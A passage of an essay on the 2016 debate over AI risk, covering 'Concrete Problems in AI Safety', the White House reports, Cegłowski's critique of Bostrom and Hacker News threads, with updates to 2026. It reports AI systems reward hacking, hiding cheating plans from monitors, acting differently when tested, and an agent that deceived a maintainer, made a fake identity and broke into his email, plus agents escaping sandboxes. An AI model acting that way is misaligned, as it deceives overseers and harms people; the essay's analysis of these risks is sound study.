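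Two months later Dario Amodei, who had moved from Google to OpenAI, discussed the paper with Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, published the interview in *Transcript* (Conn 2016). In the introduction, Ariel Conn had noticed that researchers at public meetings insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then brought up control and transparency, which also matter in the long term. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu had compared worrying about distant AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn replied that solving overpopulation now would spare Mars the problem.

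Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He told Baum that their scenarios were roughly what would happen if a system more powerful than people had the problems described in the paper. He called his disagreement with them tactical. He wanted problems he could test, so that an experiment might show that a system had one part of a fault but not another, and he could try again. He was also pleased with the paper's reception. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, had told a journalist that these were "the right people asking the right questions".

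Baum agreed that the two camps were closer than they sounded, but suspected that indifference was the greater obstacle. When he raised social questions as a young engineer, his colleagues told him that was nice and to get back to work. Amodei did not mind if most researchers took that attitude, as long as enough others worked on safety, and he thought the number doing so was growing. Baum was less sure that researchers naturally move to the topics where they are most needed.

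On this account, near-term and long-term work do not conflict, because a method that stops a robot from covering its camera might also restrain a more capable system. That is an empirical bet, and the paper itself gives a reason to doubt it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone, so that the designers can catch a system that exploits it. But the paper acknowledges that a capable enough system might recognize the trip wire and do its damage elsewhere. Experiments on weak systems could then go well for years without revealing the failure that Bostrom feared.

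### Reward hacking by 2026

Of the five problems, reward hacking has most clearly gone from a thought experiment to a common practical problem. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others trained simulated robots on people's judgements of which of two video clips looked better. One robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The method developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies used to make language models helpful.

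In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model in training on programming tasks sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem, for instance by making the program quit before the tests could fail. Its written reasoning often included the plan to cheat. When the researchers penalized it for writing such plans, it stopped writing them down but continued to cheat.

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, Field (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, described RLHF as a temporary fix, since it rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, which is not the same as helping them. Christiano's example was an agent tested by the UK AI Security Institute. It ran on Claude,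 a model from Anthropic, the company that Amodei later co-founded. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid what it had done, created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

Field presents this as a case of gaming the grading, but it looks at least as much like a severe side effect, because the agent was pursuing its assigned task and treated the maintainer as the robot treats the vase. Tricking one maintainer is a long way from taking over a country, but under either reading the case is much stronger evidence than anything available in 2016 that a system can deceive people to finish a job.

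"Concrete Problems", which Christiano co-wrote, already contained the argument that connects the two. If a person's approval determines a system's reward, the system has an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". No system in 2016 could act on that incentive, but Christiano thinks this may soon change. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives his lower figure for an actual takeover. Both figures are one expert's judgements, and no experiment yields such numbers.

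Testing has meanwhile become harder. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's observation that AI systems can notice a test and adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants. Inspecting the cleaning robot one day in five would then no longer be enough, because a robot that recognises inspection days can clean on those days and cover its camera on the rest. Christiano told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

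## Expert panels, companies and the White House, September to December 2016

In the last four months of 2016, a university panel, five companies and the White House took public positions on questions HN users had been arguing about. All of them concentrated on near-term risk. HN users ended the year with a long dispute over a talk that compared the fear of superintelligence to a religion.

### The Stanford panel

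Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who later co-wrote the study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, had conceived a Stanford project to follow the effects of AI for a hundred years. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), was about city life and ran to 28,000 words, according to GeekWire. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat" to humankind, on the grounds that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intent of their own, or was likely to do so soon.

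The HN thread on the report got 152 points and 88 comments. Some commenters noted that the reassurance covered only the years to 2030. That limit matters because a danger that arrives in 2040 might still need work that starts in 2016. Even the period to 2030 now looks less safe, since Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover between November 2026 and November 2029.

Others replied that a system can be dangerous without intent. They were right, but the panel had also mentioned lasting goals, and Bostrom's argument needs something like those. Another reply was that corporations already pursue goals that conflict with human interests. A company can do harm that none of its employees wants, but it works at human speed and consists of people, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

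One commenter called the paperclip maximizer a poor example of a dumb but dangerous system. This is correct, because the machine in the story has a stupid goal but must be clever enough to outwit everybody. Tay is a better example because it caused trouble without being intelligent.

Two users, ThomPete and argonaut, argued over whether experts had foreseen AlphaGo's win. The question matters because the panel's reassurance rested on expert judgement. The answer depends on the date. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs then, guessed that machines might need another ten years, though he said he disliked making predictions. That December, researchers including David Silver reported a network that predicted experts' moves about 55% of the time and beat a traditional Go program without search. Anyone who followed that work had good reason to shorten Coulom's estimate.

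None of this shows when AGI will arrive. Experts have also predicted advances too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Errors in both directions are a reason to give a wider range of dates, including later ones.

### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind were its first co-chairs. The companies promised in its tenets to spread the benefits of AI widely, protect privacy, make AI systems understandable to people, and oppose uses that would violate human rights. The tenets included no tests that products had to pass and no penalty for breaking a promise.

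This invited suspicion that the companies wanted to forestall regulation. They said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments, and there is no good evidence of a hidden purpose. But a voluntary body can weaken the case for regulation whatever its founders intend. That summer Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had used OpenAI, another voluntary effort, in this way. In a submission to the White House, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he cited OpenAI as a sign that the private sector was "ahead of the curve" and urged officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms.

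The Partnership later admitted many charities and research groups as members. One of them, the digital rights organisation Access Now, resigned in 2020 and said it had seen no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

### The White House on General AI

The government had begun its own inquiry in May. Officials held five public workshops, asked for written comments in June, and received 161. On 12 October they published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

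Most of its 23 recommendations concerned existing systems. The council wanted agencies that use AI in decisions about individuals to make sure it was effective and fair. It also wanted the government to fund long-term research and finish a single policy on autonomous weapons, and it asked AI researchers to learn from safety engineers. The council was cautious about regulation. It said that if a self-driving car creates a risk that existing rules might cover, officials should start with those rules and adapt them where necessary.

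The council agreed with "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that General AI, its name for what HN users called AGI, was at least decades away. Two of President Obama's advisers, John Holdren and Megan Smith, wrote in a covering letter that human-level machines were "very unlikely" within 20 years.

This fits badly with a survey of AI researchers that the council also cited, in which half of the respondents thought General AI at least 50% likely by 2040. If "very unlikely" means less than 10% by 2036, a researcher in the middle of that group who gives exactly 50% would have to put more than 40 percentage points on the following four years. The council fairly called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but the same uncertainty applies to "very unlikely". Halfway through the 20 years, general-purpose language models write software and prove theorems that had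 defeated mathematicians. People still dispute whether this counts as General AI, but the letter was clearly too confident.

The council's policy argument depended less on dates. It wrote that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-to-medium-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

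The submissions give this some support, because the two sides disagreed about the future but wanted overlapping research. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. He still asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not keep up. Bostrom's institute asked for research on scalable oversight and reward hacking, two of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It also asked for work on interruptibility, which means a system has no incentive to resist being stopped, and on methods for inferring what people want.

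The overlap does not extend to measures that make sense only if the fears are right, such as a limit on how capable a company's systems may be. Postponing those measures is reasonable if there will be plenty of warning, and Obama thought there would be. He told *Wired* that autumn that there was some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades away, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

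Researchers at the workshops had proposed three kinds of milestone: success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housecleaning as well as a person; a single method that replaced several specialised ones; and progress on transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned in one area to another. Within a decade, language models went a long way towards the second and third, while the housecleaning robot had still not arrived.

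MIRI called the council's report "very promising", chiefly because it acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. This was a generous reading, since the council also told officials not to let superintelligence drive policy. MIRI may have been pleased because the council took the subject more seriously than some respondents did. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient, which Bostrom's argument does not require. Hagemann wanted doomsday scenarios left to "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". MIRI picked its excerpts from the submissions for their relevance to safety and long-term outcomes, so they do not show what most of the 161 respondents cared about.

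The White House published a separate report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on 20 December. The October report had already warned that automation would hurt low-wage workers most. On HN a month before, Fricken had complained that the hype about automation was "out of control" and that nobody was looking at the technology. Fricken said a well-known Oxford study of 2013 suggested that most jobs would disappear within a decade. That was itself an exaggeration, because the study put 47% of US jobs at high risk, over perhaps a decade or two. Neither Fricken nor the White House expected well-paid programmers to be among the first people whose work AI could do.

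The government's attitude has changed since. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In 2016 the White House had assigned a subcommittee led by science and commerce officials to watch for milestones. The new name shows that "superintelligence" is no longer an embarrassing word in Washington, but it is little guide to what the task force will do.

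### "The Idea That Eats Smart People"

On 29 October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and well-known critic of the technology industry, gave a talk in Zagreb criticizing Bostrom's book. He published the text as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his site Idle Words. He listed the premises he thought Bostrom's argument needed: minds exist, they arise from ordinary physics, many kinds are possible, computers can get much faster, an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed, and it would want to improve itself. His best objections concern the last two.

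Cegłowski observed that AI was succeeding because companies fed huge amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks. A trained network is opaque, and he saw no part of it that a program could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. The program could only train again on more data. Matthew Gray replied for MIRI in January 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which gave the example of an AI that discovers a quicker way to do its own arithmetic, installs the change and restarts.

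Gray's example shows that a program can improve itself once, but an intelligence explosion requires the gains to keep coming. Suppose the first improvement makes a system 10% more capable. If each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every improvement adds another 10%, compounded, the system is about 117 times as capable after 50 rounds. Neither Cegłowski nor Gray had evidence about which case was closer to the truth.

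Cegłowski also argued that an AI would need a childhood. Children take years to learn from the world and from other people, and an AI that learns from people would have to learn at their pace. Gray replied that a machine can learn from many places at once. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's health service handles in 3.6 hours. One year of the service's data would contain about 50,000 years of medical experience. This is a good answer for anything that people have recorded, but a machine can't use a record of a consultation to try a different treatment and see what happens.

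Gray's other example was wrong. He thought AlphaGo had probably played about as many training games as Lee Sedol. Lee would have had to play 13 games every day of his life to match just the 160,000 human games AlphaGo started from. AlphaGo learned much less from each game than Lee did and won because it could get through so many, which supports Cegłowski's point about data as well as Gray's about speed.

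Much of the rest of the talk takes what Cegłowski called the outside view. If people in robes tell you that a UFO is coming, he argued, you can be right to dismiss them even if you can't refute them. He thought believers in superintelligence looked similar, because they promised immortality and asked for money. Gray agreed that this is evidence, but thought it should count for less once you have heard the arguments. She pointed out that people who bet against the Wright brothers because earlier inventors had failed would have lost. Cegłowski's own opening story supports Gray's point. Before the first atomic test, physicists wondered whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and they settled the question by calculation, regardless of how strange the worry sounded.

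Cegłowski's practical complaint was that the people building a powerful system of surveillance were "distracted by a crazy idea". He wanted them to think about how people could use AI to exploit each other. Gray expected attention to one danger to draw attention to related ones, and argued that work on the harder problem needs to start earlier. The White House report slightly supports Gray's view, because it gave about a page to superintelligence and most of the rest to regulation, jobs, fairness and weapons. But Cegłowski was talking about Silicon Valley's leaders, and a government report is little evidence of what distracts them.

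### Was the talk fair to Bostrom?

The largest HN thread on the talk, in December 2016, drew 580 comments, according to a list the moderator dang posted when thoughtpeddler resubmitted *Superintelligence* in 2026. HackerNews Readings has a few comments from that time. On 22 December kobayashi, who had just read Bostrom's book and was apparently writing about the talk, accused its author of cherry-picking quotations and attacking a straw man. Another commenter could not believe that anyone who had read the book would seriously offer "The Argument From My Roommate", in which Cegłowski recalls a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*.

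The next day mundo, already a sceptic, answered that this was surely a joke and that singling it out was uncharitable. mundo thought other points were important: that we understand minds as poorly as alchemists understood matter, that a superintelligent AI need not have the motives Bostrom fears, and that counting all future lives to justify a budget is a trick.

Kobayashi's complaint is justified on at least two points. Cegłowski told his audience that Bostrom considers an intelligence explosion inevitable given modest assumptions, but Bostrom warns in his preface that the book is probably wrong in a number of ways. Cegłowski's paperclip machine also "becomes sentient" before it turns on people, although the argument does not require sentience.

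The roommate example may be a joke, but it raises a fair question about motives. Gray accepted that people do not maximize anything and that engineers might build similarly unambitious machines. But he pointed out that companies earn more from systems that do more, and that it is easier to write down "as much as possible" than to define laziness.

mundo was right that a large enough number of future people can make any tiny probability look urgent. The case for safety research does not have to rest on them, though. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths without counting a single future person. The dispute is then about whether 1% is reasonable, and multiplying by trillions does not help to settle it.

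The alchemy comparison has fared worst. Two HN users had argued about the same question in November. arisAlexis doubted that anyone needed to understand intelligence fully to build it. T-A agreed with that but insisted that "we have no theory of intelligence". There is still no accepted theory, and companies built capable language models without one. Ignorance like the alchemists' is therefore no longer a reason to expect failure, but the lack of a theory makes the models harder to predict.

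Also on 23 December, philipkglass called Bostrom's book "watery" and made a more technical objection. Bostrom treats AI as an attempt to approximate an ideal agent that calculates the probability of every outcome and picks the action with the best expected result. He then shows that such an agent could turn any request into a reason to take over the universe. In philipkglass's view, this proved only that nobody should build one, and leading researchers were not trying to. The companies later built something different, but training language models to score well on tasks brought back part of the problem as reward hacking.

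### The thread of June 2026

When thoughtpeddler submitted the talk again on 1 June 2026, many commenters graded it on its predictions. holmesworcester thought Cegłowski understood the case for AI doom unusually well but answered it badly. Cegłowski had argued that even Einstein could not talk a cat into a carrier. emtel replied that owners get cats into carriers all the time, and that people can do the same with a tiger by drugging its food. ethin called this brute force, but it depends on knowledge of tranquillisers that the tiger lacks. socalgal2 pointed out that several of the arguments, including the one that people cannot even build a secure webcam, suggest that we would fail to control a superintelligence but give no reason to think it won't exist.

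The commenters were still divided on self-improvement. zarzavat wrote that progress had needed only "a ridiculous amount of money", which is close to what Cegłowski said about data. tim333 expected a shortage of computing power to prevent a sudden takeoff, because an AI told to train a hundred better versions of itself would quickly run out of machines. d_silin put recursive self-improvement "in the same league as 'perpetual motion'" and asked how an AI could keep improving matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. By November OpenAI's AI had found a faster method for very large matrices and then, as Andreas Maier reported that month, proved that no method can have a better exponent. So AI could improve the arithmetic, but d_silin was right that the improvement has a limit. However, most progress in AI came from better network designs and training, as crlang44 had already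 replied, and nobody has proved such a limit there.

zarzavat also thought AI had been easier to align, meaning to make it do what people want, than anyone had feared. ToValueFunfetti called this premature, since current models flatter their users, lie about their progress, get around access restrictions and behave differently when they notice a test. dan-robertson observed that the old stories about machines that take orders too literally had mostly not come true. Models usually understand what a person means, and reward hacking is the nearest thing to the old fear. This is closer to what Scott Alexander had feared in 2015, a machine that understands its makers and carries on anyway.

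Animats wrote that nobody had predicted the real problems, such as flattery, confident errors and square miles of data centres. AndrewKemendo, one of the sceptics of 2015, replied with a link to his 2016 HN comment, which he said had predicted AGI's huge economic effects and the advantage that large companies would get from their users' data. By contrast, reducesuffering said the worriers had been vindicated and cited the stock market value of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. A high share price shows that investors expect Nvidia to sell many chips, and they could expect that with or without an AI takeover.

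That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their closed environments and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The incident prompted one attempt to grade the early warnings more systematically, with Anthropic's Claude as the judge. Claude read three works by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, along with a conversation from 2013, and assessed how prescient each was. It judged that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about what the technology would look like.

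That verdict is plausible, but the method is weak. Whoever ran the exercise chose the documents after a striking incident that seemed to confirm them, included no sceptics from the same years for comparison, and did not vet the results. Claude checked its own work and knew how events had turned out. It also had an awkward connection to the material, because Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei took part in the 2013 conversation.
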